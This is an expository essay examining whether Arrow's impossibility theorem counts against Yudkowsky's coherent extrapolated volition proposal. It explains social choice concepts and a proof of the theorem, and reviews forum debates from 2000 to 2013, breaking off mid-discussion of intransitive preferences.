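# Arrow's impossibility theorem as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition

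## What coherent extrapolated volition asks a machine to do

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. The machine would work out what people would want if they were better informed, more reflective and closer to the people they wish to be, and would act on those wishes to the extent that the wishes agree.

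The designer must therefore idealise each person's wishes, then combine the idealised wishes of billions of people into something a single machine can act on. Social choice theory, a field of economics and political theory, deals with a problem much like the second. In its best-known result, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of merging people's rankings into a collective ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Some writers on rationalist forums, mostly between 2008 and 2015, took this to rule CEV out, and others replied that the theorem does not apply. Judging between them requires knowing what Yudkowsky proposed, especially how far he committed himself to a particular way of combining wishes.

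### A goal that the programmers do not write

In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) announced the essay under its first title, "Collective Volition", and said it "isn't technical". The essay is about what objective a safe superintelligence should pursue. He treated that question as separate from the problems of building such a machine and keeping its objective stable while it rewrites its own code.

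*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes referring the choice of moral principles back to humanity instead of having programmers choose some and install them. Yudkowsky argues that human motives are too numerous for programmers to do this well. He imagines a psychology with 245 components. If the programmers write down only ten, the machine will disregard the other 235, and may, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The programmers may also be wrong about the ten. Arbital's later wiki article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have asked for glorious deaths in battle if they had given a superintelligence their own values. Present-day programmers might look just as misguided to their descendants, and Yudkowsky thinks they have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

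### Decisions and volitions

Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains the diamond. He guesses and asks for A, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's decision. Fred's volition is for box B, because he wants the diamond and asked for A only because he was wrong about where it was. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

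The gap here is small because Fred with one extra fact is still recognisably Fred. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he cannot yet frame. Chance events along the way might also change who he became. Even so, the present Fred has relevant wishes. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system in paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

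Extrapolation is the step from the actual Fred to his volition, which is what he would want if he were better informed, more reflective and more the person he wishes to be. The machine would start from a model of Fred's mind, add information about the world, do "something complicated", in Yudkowsky's phrase, and arrive at an estimate of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky does not say how the complicated part works, but he does say which directions the extrapolation should take.

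The first condition, that people knew more, applies to the diamond example. The second, that they thought faster, applies to a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

The third condition, that people were more the people they wished they were, matters more morally. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. But he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his own plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

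The fourth condition is that people had grown up farther together. The machine should model them as they would develop while talking to and influencing one another, because modeling each person as making every decision in isolation would poorly predict what they would become. It should also extrapolate how people would want to be extrapolated, so Fred's volition should include only the desires he would want it to include.

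None of this guarantees a tidy answer, so Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can be untidy.

*Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on factors nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred will not want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he does not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once somebody explained it, as with his wish for box B. At medium distance, as with his rejection of the murder, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky calls these quantities "ad hoc", expects to replace them, and gives no units for them.

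### From one person to everyone

Yudkowsky wants the volitions of the whole population to produce "a single final output decision", which makes social choice theory relevant to CEV. He considers having the machine serve each person's volition separately but rejects this as a starting point. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as an individual (he mentions infants and chimpanzees) and what happens when one person's wishes affect another. If the programmers settled those questions and then put separate individual volitions in charge, no process would exist for correcting their decisions.

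Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean the agreement that the machine should act on. It requires strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that have little spread or muddle on the point, and no strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they back their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. It is therefore "not a simple question of a majority vote". A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

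Suppose that example involves 100 people, and the 60 who lean towards a measure have a weight of 1 each. If the weights are simply added, the ten opponents outweigh them only if each has a weight above 6. But Yudkowsky never says the weights are added, and he writes that it "should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". On that principle, the ten might be able to block the measure with smaller weights, though not to pass one of their own.

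A similar asymmetry applies to what he calls influence, the action the machine takes based on coherent wishes. Ruling out a narrow range of futures should require less agreement than steering humanity into one, and distance and spread should weaken the case for steering much faster than the case for prohibiting. In his example, there is an 80% probability that people's far-future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. This may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

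Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, no way to measure the strength of a wish and no rule for how much muddle reduces its weight. His examples also involve a single proposal that some people favour and others oppose, which is the easy case because Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options.

Yudkowsky also appeals to majorities elsewhere in the essay. He expects a majority of extrapolated volitions to correct his own mistakes, and he says that they would have to settle how to judge wisdom and kindness by majority vote. He concedes that a bloc of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Asked how detailed the extrapolation has to be, he says that something like individual volitions voting will "perhaps" emerge from it, and perhaps not.

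Yudkowsky took most of this back within two days of writing the essay. He decided that he had confused a description of a pleasant world to live in with a specification for the machine's first procedure. He moved the rules about coherence and influence into the description, as "auxiliary dynamics". They might still appear in the first procedure, but only if they did not make it too hard to change later. He worried that a built-in requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to remove, since people would have to compromise on removing it. He left the original passages in place with a note about the change. Arguments for or against CEV that rely on the 60% and the 10% therefore concern a rule that he had partly withdrawn before most people read it. CEV still needs some rule, because it has to turn billions of volitions into one output.

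Arbital's article keeps the idea that intensity matters, so that a few people with a strong preference might counterbalance many with a weak one. It applies this to animals, arguing that a small group that strongly objects to hurting them should be able to prevent it because most of humanity would gain little from it. The closest the article comes to a worked rule for combining preferences is an example in which two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. If there is a kind both would like, you bring that. Otherwise, you find a kind that one likes and the other is lukewarm about, and toss a coin or something similar to decide who wins. This is sensible for two people, but it is much less clear how to extend it to all of humanity.

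### Orderings, profiles and rules

Social choice theorists have more exact terms for the combining step. Suppose five flatmates want to order one dinner to share, choosing from pizza, curry and noodles. Ana, Ben and Cleo prefer pizza, then curry, then noodles. Dev and Eve prefer curry, then noodles, then pizza.

Each flatmate's ranking is a *preference ordering*. It is complete, meaning the person can compare any two dishes (ties are allowed), and transitive, meaning someone who ranks pizza above curry and curry above noodles also ranks pizza above noodles. The list of all five orderings is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* turns every admissible profile into a collective ranking. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, person *i* has the ordering *Rᵢ*, the profile is ⟨*R*₁, …, *Rₙ*⟩, and the rule is a function *F* that yields the collective preference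 *R* = *F*(*R*₁, …, *Rₙ*).

Different rules can give different answers for the same profile. One rule counts first places. Pizza gets three, curry two and noodles none, so the collective ranking is pizza, curry, noodles. Another rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Pizza then scores 6, curry 3 + 4 = 7 and noodles 2, so curry wins. A rule must produce a collective ranking for every profile it accepts, and there can be many. Leaving ties aside, three dishes allow six orderings, so five people can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles.

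Both of these rules use only *ordinal* information, the order in which each person ranks the options. *Cardinal* information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's preferences. If Ana rates pizza 10, curry 9 and noodles 0, she would hardly mind getting curry instead of pizza. If she rates them 10, 1 and 0, curry is nearly as bad as noodles. Her ordering is the same in both cases, so only cardinal information distinguishes them.

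Cardinal information does not by itself allow comparisons between people. Ana's numbers have an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperatures do. Replacing her scale *W* with *aW* + *b*, where *a* is positive, leaves her preferences unchanged, and Dev can rescale his numbers with a different *a* and *b*. Saying that Dev cares more about curry than Ana does about pizza requires a further assumption that puts their gains in a common unit. Yudkowsky's example of the 60% and the 10% relies on such a comparison, since it weighs one group's strong preference against another group's minor one, but he does not say where the common unit comes from.

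In CEV the options are possible futures, or possible programs for the machine to run next, and the profile consists of extrapolated volitions instead of stated tastes. These volitions fit Arrow's framework imperfectly, because one with a lot of spread is closer to a range of possible orderings than to a single ordering, and a muddled one may not be an ordering at all. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) adds that human beings do not maximise any numerical measure of value. He writes that the machine should work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, and that what it would want is a special case of that. The inputs to CEV could therefore be richer or messier than rankings. But if even well-behaved rankings proved hard to combine, messier inputs would help little unless they added useful information.

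Arrow started from a problem close to the one a CEV programmer faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he looked for a procedure that could be chosen before anyone's preferences were known, so it had to work whatever they turned out to be. The programmer also has to supply a first combining rule before the machine has extrapolated anyone. If the programmer picked the rule by checking which one gave the nicest answer, the programmer would be making the decision that CEV was meant to leave to humanity. This leaves the question of whether any acceptable rule exists for that step.

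## Arrow's theorem and its proof

### The Condorcet cycle

Three people have to choose between A, B and C. The first ranks them ABC, with A best and C worst. The second ranks them BCA and the third CAB. A natural way to merge these rankings is to hold a majority vote on each pair of options. The first and third people prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. The first and second prefer B to C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. The second and third prefer C to A, so C beats A by 2 to 1, although a person who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C.

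The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785. The majorities form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. Voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third doesn't help, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if the group starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C.

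Leaving ties aside, three people can rank three options in 6³ = 216 ways, and only 12 of those produce a majority cycle. But a programmer who has to choose the rule before knowing anyone's preferences can't count on avoiding those 12.

Arrow opened *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) with the same example, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three options, and then asked whether some other method would do better. Condorcet and his successors had studied voting methods one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's innovation was to write down properties that a method ought to have and ask which methods have all of them.

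### What Arrow proved

Suppose there are finitely many people and at least three options. Then no aggregation rule always produces a complete and transitive collective ranking while also meeting these four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of preference orderings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
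- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA)*: if every person ranks two options the same way in one profile as in another, the collective ranking of those two options is also the same in both profiles.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always appear in the collective ranking, for every pair of options and every profile.

The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* gives the theorem in this form, following the 1963 edition of Arrow's book. The 1950 paper had two other conditions in place of weak Pareto: moving an option up in people's rankings could never count against it, and no collective preference could be fixed regardless of what people wanted. Arrow derived weak Pareto from those two conditions and IIA. He called his conditions value judgements and accepted that people might question them.

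Pairwise majority voting meets all four conditions and fails only because it sometimes produces a cycle. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) use this to restate the theorem: any rule that compares every pair of options and meets the four conditions produces a cycle for some profile. They also proved the stronger result that, for some profile, the cycle includes every option. A cycle among three poor options would do little harm if a fourth option beat them all, but when the cycle includes every option, none beats all the others.

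"Dictator" is a technical term here, and a dictator in this sense may have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-member committee on which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. Zelig is therefore always in the majority, so majority voting makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows other people. The example works because it excludes every profile in which Zelig stands alone. An unrestricted domain includes those profiles, so a dictator there gets his way even when everybody else wants the opposite. A dictator's ranking must match the collective ranking in every profile in the domain, not just the actual one.

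### The proof

The proof shows that any rule has a dictator if it always yields a complete and transitive ranking and meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA. Cato, a social choice theorist, describes the usual method, which first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair, and then that any powerful group contains a smaller powerful group. The course slides *Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* give a short version by the economist Amartya Sen.

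A group is *decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group strictly prefers A to B, whatever other people prefer. Under majority voting among five flatmates, any three are decisive. A group is *almost decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group strictly prefers A to B and everyone outside it strictly prefers B to A.

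The proof has to establish that a group that wins when everyone else opposes it also wins when some outsiders support it. The conditions don't directly require this, and a perverse rule might work otherwise.

Under IIA, one profile is enough to show that a group is almost decisive for A over B. Suppose that in one profile everyone in the group prefers A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the rule puts A above B. By IIA, the rule must also put A above B in every other profile with that split.

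#### Power over one pair spreads to all pairs

Let G be a group that is almost decisive for A over B, and let C be any third option. Take any profile in which everyone in G prefers A to C. People outside G may rank A and C however they like. To find out how the rule ranks A and C, construct a second profile by moving B:

| People | Ranking in the second profile |
|---|---|
| Everyone in G | A, B, C |
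| Everyone else | B first, then A and C in the same order as before |

Any further options can go at the bottom. Unrestricted domain ensures that the rule gives a result for this profile. Everyone in G prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A, so the collective ranking puts A above B. Everyone prefers B to C, so by weak Pareto it puts B above C. By transitivity, it puts A above C.

Nobody has changed their ranking of A and C, so by IIA the rule also puts A above C in the original profile. People outside G could rank A and C in any way in that profile, so G is fully decisive for A over C.

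We can replace A instead of B by a similar argument. Start with any profile in which everyone in G prefers C to B. Now give everyone in G the ranking C, A, B, and have everyone else put A below both B and C, keeping those two in their original order. Everyone prefers C to A, so weak Pareto puts C above A. G is almost decisive for A over B, so A is above B. So C is above B, and G is decisive for C over B.

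A group with power over one pair also has power over any pair made by swapping one of the two options for a third. Repeating this reaches every pair. For example, G can get from "A over B" to "A over C", then to "B over C", then to "B over A", which reverses the original pair. It can also go from "A over B" to "A over C" and back, which makes it fully decisive for the original pair. With only two options, there is no third to swap in, so the theorem needs at least three options and does not apply to majority voting between two.

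#### A decisive group contains a smaller decisive group

Now let G be a decisive group with at least two members. Split it into two smaller groups, H and K, and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Everyone in H | A, B, C |
| Everyone in K | C, A, B |
| Everyone outside G | B, C, A |

These are the three rankings from the Condorcet cycle, but held by groups instead of individuals. Everyone in G prefers A to B, so the collective ranking puts A above B. Because the collective ranking is complete, it must also include a comparison of B and C.

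Suppose the social ranking puts C above B. The members of K prefer C to B and everyone else prefers B to C, so K is almost decisive for C over B.

Suppose instead that the social ranking has B above C or level with C. Since A is above B, A is also above C by transitivity. The members of H prefer A to C and everyone else prefers C to A, so H is almost decisive for A over C.

In both cases, a smaller group, either H or K, has power over one pair, and that power spreads until the group is decisive over all pairs. The argument still works if G is the whole population, in which case the last row of the table is empty.

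#### One person remains

Weak Pareto implies that the group containing everyone is decisive. Whenever a decisive group of two or more people is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive. Because the population is finite, repeatedly splitting the decisive part must eventually leave one person. If each split is as even as possible, 33 rounds are enough to get from eight billion people to one. That person is decisive for every pair of options and is therefore a dictator, so no rule can meet all the conditions.

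The proof doesn't identify the dictator, because that depends on the rule. It requires a finite population, because with infinitely many people the decisive groups could keep shrinking without ever reaching a single person. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) puts the same point in terms of an *ultrafilter*, which is a family of groups that meets three conditions. First, any two groups in the family overlap, and their overlap is also in the family. Second, any larger group containing a group in the family is also in the family. Third, for every group, the family includes either that group or the group of everyone else, but not both. The decisive groups form an ultrafilter, and on a finite population every ultrafilter includes a group of one person.

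Gammie's *Theory Arrow* contains a computer-checked version of Sen's proof. Nielsen's *Limits to collective decision making* explains, for general readers, another proof that finds the dictator more directly. Everyone starts by ranking some option S first, and then they move it to last place one person at a time. Nielsen first shows that when each person ranks S either first or last, the collective ranking must also put S first or last. S therefore drops from first to last in the collective ranking when one particular person moves it, and that person turns out to be the dictator.

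The theorem needs every one of its conditions. If you give up any one of them, some rule will satisfy the others:

| Condition | What it does in the proof | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, transitive ranking | Gives A over C from A over B and B over C, and leaves only two cases when a group splits | Pairwise majority voting |
| Unrestricted domain | Allows the proof to use whatever profiles it needs | Majority voting among three people, limited to profiles in which two of them share a strict ranking |
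| Weak Pareto | Supplies one of the two comparisons when power spreads, and makes the whole population decisive | The same fixed ranking whatever people want |
| IIA | Carries a result from one profile to others | Points for first, second and third place |
| Non-dictatorship | Contradicts the final step | Copying one person's ranking |

Nobody would want a machine to use the rules that ignore everyone or copy one person, but scoring by points is an ordinary way to run a vote. So the case against CEV has to include a reason for insisting on IIA, which requires being clear about what IIA is.

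### IIA is not menu independence

IIA keeps the options fixed and compares two profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example:

| Person | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | BAC |
| 2 | BCA | CAB |
| 3 | CAB | BCA |

In both profiles, person 1 prefers A to C, while persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The profiles differ only in where people rank B, so under IIA the collective ranking of A and C must be the same in both. Majority voting meets this requirement because the vote between A and C doesn't involve B.

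Menu independence concerns what happens when the set of available options, which economists call a menu, changes while everyone's preferences stay fixed. Suppose a group would choose A when only A and B are available. Under menu independence, if C becomes available, the group may switch to C but not to B.

A rule can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) gives an example with seven voters. Two rank the options ABC, two rank them CAB and three rank them BCA. Under the flatmates' points rule (2, 1 and 0), B wins with 8 points, ahead of C with 7 and A with 6. If C is no longer available and the voters score A and B again, with 1 point for first place and 0 for second, A wins by 4 to 3. Removing C, which wasn't going to win, changes the winner from B to A, so this method fails menu independence.

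But the method doesn't fail IIA as Arrow originally stated it. Arrow's version covers menus of any size and requires that the choice from a menu depend only on how people rank the options on that menu. The method satisfies this if voters score each menu afresh. If they instead score all three options once and keep using those scores whatever is available, the method is menu independent but fails IIA, because voters can change which of A and B has more points just by moving C in their rankings.

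Menu independence in Arrow's theorem comes from the requirement of a collective ranking, not from IIA. If a group always chooses the highest available option on one fixed ranking, adding C can't make it switch from A to B. Arrow wrote in 1950 that the ranking requirement connects choices from different menus while individual preferences stay fixed, whereas IIA keeps the menu fixed while preferences vary.

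Arrow's examples were less careful. In one, a candidate dies after the voters submit their rankings, and Arrow argues that the result should depend only on how they ranked the survivors. In another, three club members score four candidates, from 4 points for their favourite down to 1 for their least favourite. Two of them rank the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and the third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Candidate *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y* drops out and the members rescore the other three, *x* and *z* tie with 7 points each. Arrow offered this as a failure of IIA, but it is a failure of menu independence, because the list of candidates changed while the members' preferences stayed the same.

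Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, says that Arrow helped to create this misunderstanding, and suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) also mentions the confusion, adding that Arrow himself allegedly shared it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1991 paper by Bordes and Tideman as a defence of Arrow against this charge. Whatever Arrow had in mind, the proof uses the condition that compares profiles.

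People arguing about CEV on forums often confused the two conditions as well. The mistake is easy to make because "adding C shouldn't affect the choice between A and B" sounds like a plain-English version of IIA. But an argument against menu independence may not be an argument against IIA. Blin discusses an example adapted from Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers steak to spaghetti. On learning that lobster is also available, the diner takes this as a sign of a good kitchen and decides to have the spaghetti. One person can sensibly break menu independence in this way, but that is no reason why a group's ranking of steak and spaghetti should depend on how much its members like lobster.

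CEV might avoid the theorem by making choices without a collective ranking, since the "single final output decision" Yudkowsky asked for needn't come from a ranking of every possible future. The method that scores each menu afresh works this way, and it meets Arrow's original IIA. However, in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) reports that he had proved a very similar impossibility without requiring the group's choices to be consistent with one another. Kretz and Puppe object that his independence condition is far from Arrow's. Under Sen's condition, a group with power over a pair can block one of the two options whenever the other is available, whatever else is on the menu. In their view, this brings back much of the consistency across menus that Sen meant to do without. Their objection seems right, so giving up the ranking does open a way around Arrow's theorem, but the choice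 between two futures may then depend on which others are available.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that any rule meeting the four conditions leads to a cycle for at least one profile. It doesn't establish how many such profiles there are or whether people's actual preferences form one of them. For example, majority voting produces no cycle when three people all rank the options ABC, or when two of the three have identical rankings.

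According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen thought the theorem showed that rankings alone contain too little information for good social decisions. The political scientist William Riker took it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Riker's reading goes further than the proof, because a group might never encounter a profile its rule can't handle. A CEV programmer might accept the risk of encountering one, but would need some reason to think the risk is small.

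Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover strategic voting, where people misstate their preferences to get a better result. Arrow assumed that the rule receives people's true preferences, and deliberately set aside the problem of getting honest answers. A separate theorem, proved independently by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, covers that problem. It shows that if at least three options can win, every non-dictatorial voting procedure sometimes rewards a voter for lying. The two results are closely related, and Blin even argues that preventing manipulation is the strongest reason to want IIA. That reason carries less weight for CEV, because the machine would work out people's volitions from models of their minds instead of collecting ballots.

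Finally, the theorem covers only rules that take orderings as their input, so these rules can't take account of how much Ana would mind getting curry instead of pizza. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Many economists had held this view since the 1930s. Sen traces it partly to Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Economists who accepted this stopped comparing one person's gains with another's, which left them with roughly the information that voters put on a ranked ballot.

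A rule that uses strengths of preference therefore falls outside the theorem as Arrow proved it, although a version of the theorem also covers cardinal utilities that cannot be compared between people. Robbins was writing about economists, who could only observe people's behavior, whereas the machine in Yudkowsky's proposal would have a model of each person's mind.

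## The objection as it was argued on the forums

### An argument older than CEV

The Extropians mailing list was a forum for people with high hopes for future technology. In April 2000, four years before Yudkowsky wrote about CEV, its members were discussing an interview with the computer scientist Bill Joy. T.0. Morrow complained that Joy ignored Arrow's theorem when he imagined a collective "we" choosing the shape of the world. Another member asked for a reference.

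Morrow (2000), in *Re: Re: Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, answered with the Condorcet cycle. He wrote that Condorcet had eliminated majority rule as a definition of what is good for a society, and that Arrow had eliminated practically everything else. He allowed that group preferences were logically possible, since somebody could always assert that a revolutionary vanguard knew what they were. But he thought reasonable people would now find it hard to claim that they could derive group preferences from what individuals want.

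Seventeen minutes later, Hal Finney (2000) gave a more sweeping answer to the same question in *Re: Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*. He compared Arrow's theorem to the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, which has implications well beyond computing. Finney wrote that the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is that even "an omniscient, omnipotent being" could not create a world that meets the most basic postulates of fairness, at least without turning everyone into zombies. He argued that when options are mutually exclusive, any way of deciding makes somebody unhappy in an arguably unfair way.

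This is nearly the later objection to CEV, with an omnipotent being in place of a superintelligent machine. But it goes well beyond what Arrow proved. None of his conditions requires everyone to be happy with the result. If 99 people want A and one wants B, choosing A disappoints one person without violating any of the conditions. Finney's remark about zombies is closer to the theorem, which depends on allowing people's preferences to differ in every possible way.

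Robin Hanson (2000), an economist at George Mason University, replied the same morning in *Arrow's Social Choice Theorem* that Finney's conclusion might be true but didn't follow from Arrow's work. He thought plausible group preferences were if anything "too easy" to define, because there are so many candidates. The hard part, in his view, is that most people will disagree with whichever one you pick and will act on their own preferences when they can.

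Hanson also gave a technical reason, concerning Arrow's unrestricted domain condition. People who maximise expected utility attach a number to each outcome and judge a gamble by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Hanson wrote that if we consider only such people, the theorem no longer applies, and any increasing function of everyone's expected utilities meets the other conditions.

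He was right that adding utilities escapes the theorem, but it does so because it uses the sizes of the numbers, which Arrow's IIA doesn't allow, and not because it limits which orderings people can have. All three people in the Condorcet cycle could be expected utility maximisers. If each has a utility of 1 for their favourite option, 0.6 for the next and 0 for the last, their rankings of A, B and C are the same as before, so the proof still works on those three options. The totals are tied at 1.6 each. If the first person's utility for B then rises from 0.6 to 0.9, nobody's ranking changes, but B's total rises to 1.9 and B beats A.

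Morrow had a clearer view of this. In his example, Able prefers apples to oranges by three units and oranges to bananas by two, while Baker prefers oranges to bananas by five units and bananas to apples by two. If each person's least favourite fruit counts as zero, the totals are:

| Fruit | Able | Baker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Oranges | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Bananas | 0 | 2 | 2 |

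Oranges win, and Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent this. But Morrow objected that we cannot make this sort of comparison between people. Suppose one of Able's units is worth three of Baker's. Apples then score 15 and oranges 6 + 7 = 13, so apples win. An observer couldn't work out which exchange rate is right from Able's and Baker's choices.

Hanson accepted this as a reasonable worry but denied that it had anything to do with Arrow's theorem. In his view, anyone who refuses to compare people is objecting to the idea of ranking outcomes for a society, whereas Arrow accepted that idea and found that certain conditions on the ranking conflict. This isn't quite right either, because Arrow himself refused to compare people's utilities but still looked for a collective ranking, and this refusal left him with so few rules to choose from. Hanson added that he considered one of Arrow's conditions "far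 from reasonable", though he didn't name it.

The two men agreed that the theorem matters little in practice. Morrow would have bet that vote-buying, lobbying for special favours and similar problems stop any institution from getting close enough to perfection to run into it. A machine carrying out CEV would hold no elections and have no votes to sell, so it could avoid those problems and still face the problem Arrow described. Finney had overstated the theorem, but his omnipotent being was a better test of it than any real government.

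### Muehlhauser's four criteria

Most of the argument about CEV later took place on LessWrong, a rationalist forum. Early critics there mainly asked whether people's values would agree after extrapolation, and whose values the machine should count. A list of ten unsolved problems from around 2010 had one line on preference aggregation and didn't mention Arrow.

In September 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), asked readers of *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to suppose that the programmers had solved nearly everything else. In this scenario, the machine has learned people's preferences from their behavior and brain activity, and has extrapolated them. Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about a fact. The simulated people have become ideal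 reasoners, so they now agree about the facts, but they still want different things.

This is a good way to set up the problem because it removes the disagreements that better information would settle, leaving only the question of how to combine preferences. The post, which is the best-known statement of the objection on LessWrong, then gives four criteria for the machine's final utility function and says that, according to Arrow's theorem, they can all hold only if people's preferences are cardinal. It also tries to answer the objection, saying that neuroscientists have found that preferences are cardinal and that the theorem is therefore no great threat.

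The four criteria don't match Arrow's:

| Criterion in the 2011 post | Nearest condition in Arrow's theorem | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences dictate what the machine does | Non-dictatorship | Little |
| Determinism: given the same choices and utility function, the machine always decides the same way | None | Arrow's rules already give one ranking for each profile |
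| Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers action A to action B, so does the machine | Weak Pareto | Little |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the group prefers A to B, it still does after a new option C appears | IIA, in name only | This is menu independence |
| Not listed | Unrestricted domain | Without it, majority voting is enough for any population whose preferences never form a cycle |

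The list also leaves out a complete and transitive ranking, but a utility function automatically provides one because numbers are ordered.

The mistake about IIA is the most serious. Under the points rule, the five flatmates gave curry 7 points, pizza 6 and noodles 2. If they keep those scores whatever the restaurant has in stock, curry still beats pizza when the noodles run out, so the method is menu independent. It also has no dictator, always gives the same result for the same rankings, and puts one dish above another whenever everyone does. It therefore meets all four criteria in the 2011 post using only ordinal preferences, which according to the post Arrow proved impossible.

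The method does fail Arrow's IIA. Suppose Dev and Eve change their rankings from curry, noodles, pizza to curry, pizza, noodles. Pizza now gets 8 points and curry still gets 7, so pizza has overtaken curry even though all five flatmates rank those two dishes against each other as they did before. Anyone who uses Arrow's theorem against CEV has to explain what is wrong with that, and an argument about adding new options doesn't explain it, because no option was added here.

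One could reply that a "new option" in the post is one that nobody had thought of when the flatmates did their scoring. They would then have to score everything again, and the order of the old options could change. On that reading, the example no longer counts against the criterion, but the criterion still describes a change in the set of options, which Arrow's IIA doesn't concern.

The step from ordinal to cardinal preferences also has a gap. Arrow showed that rules using only orderings cannot meet his conditions, but it doesn't follow that a rule with richer information can. Able and Baker had cardinal preferences, yet the best fruit for the two of them still depended on an exchange rate between their scales, which their preferences didn't determine. Whether cardinal preferences are enough without such a rate is a separate mathematical question, to which Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler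 had published a largely discouraging answer in 1977.

Wei Dai, a regular commenter on LessWrong, made a related complaint in a comment that tied for the highest score on the post. He found the post "confused, or just confusing", and doubted that many people saw ordinal utilities and Arrow's theorem as the main obstacle to aggregating preferences. Economists already tended to describe a person's preferences with von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, numerical scales derived from choices between gambles. But such a scale has no fixed zero or unit, so infinitely many scales represent each person's preferences equally well, and there is no obviously natural way to combine one person's scales with another's. Muehlhauser answered that he didn't know how to solve that problem and that it was beyond the scope of a post about Arrow's theorem. He also agreed to change a passage that described most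 economists as thinking in ordinal terms.

Of the post's 18 comments, only Wei Dai's and the reply to it mention Arrow's theorem. In several others, people doubted the neuroscience. Eight comments are part of a side discussion about whether curiosity and adventure would survive in a world run by CEV.

### "One of the strongest objections"

In March 2013 an anonymous LessWrong user tried to repair the objection. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* names the earlier post as required reading but argues that that post's way around Arrow's theorem fails, because Kalai and Schmeidler had extended the theorem to cardinal utilities using a continuity condition. The writer concluded that a CEV programmer may have to choose between a fair rule and a transitive result, and expected Arrow's theorem to become one of the strongest objections to CEV.

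The writer was reluctant to give up transitivity, because a machine whose preferences run in a circle can be exploited. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it has B, it will pay a little to swap B for A. It will then pay to swap A for C, and again to swap C for B. It now has B again and less money.

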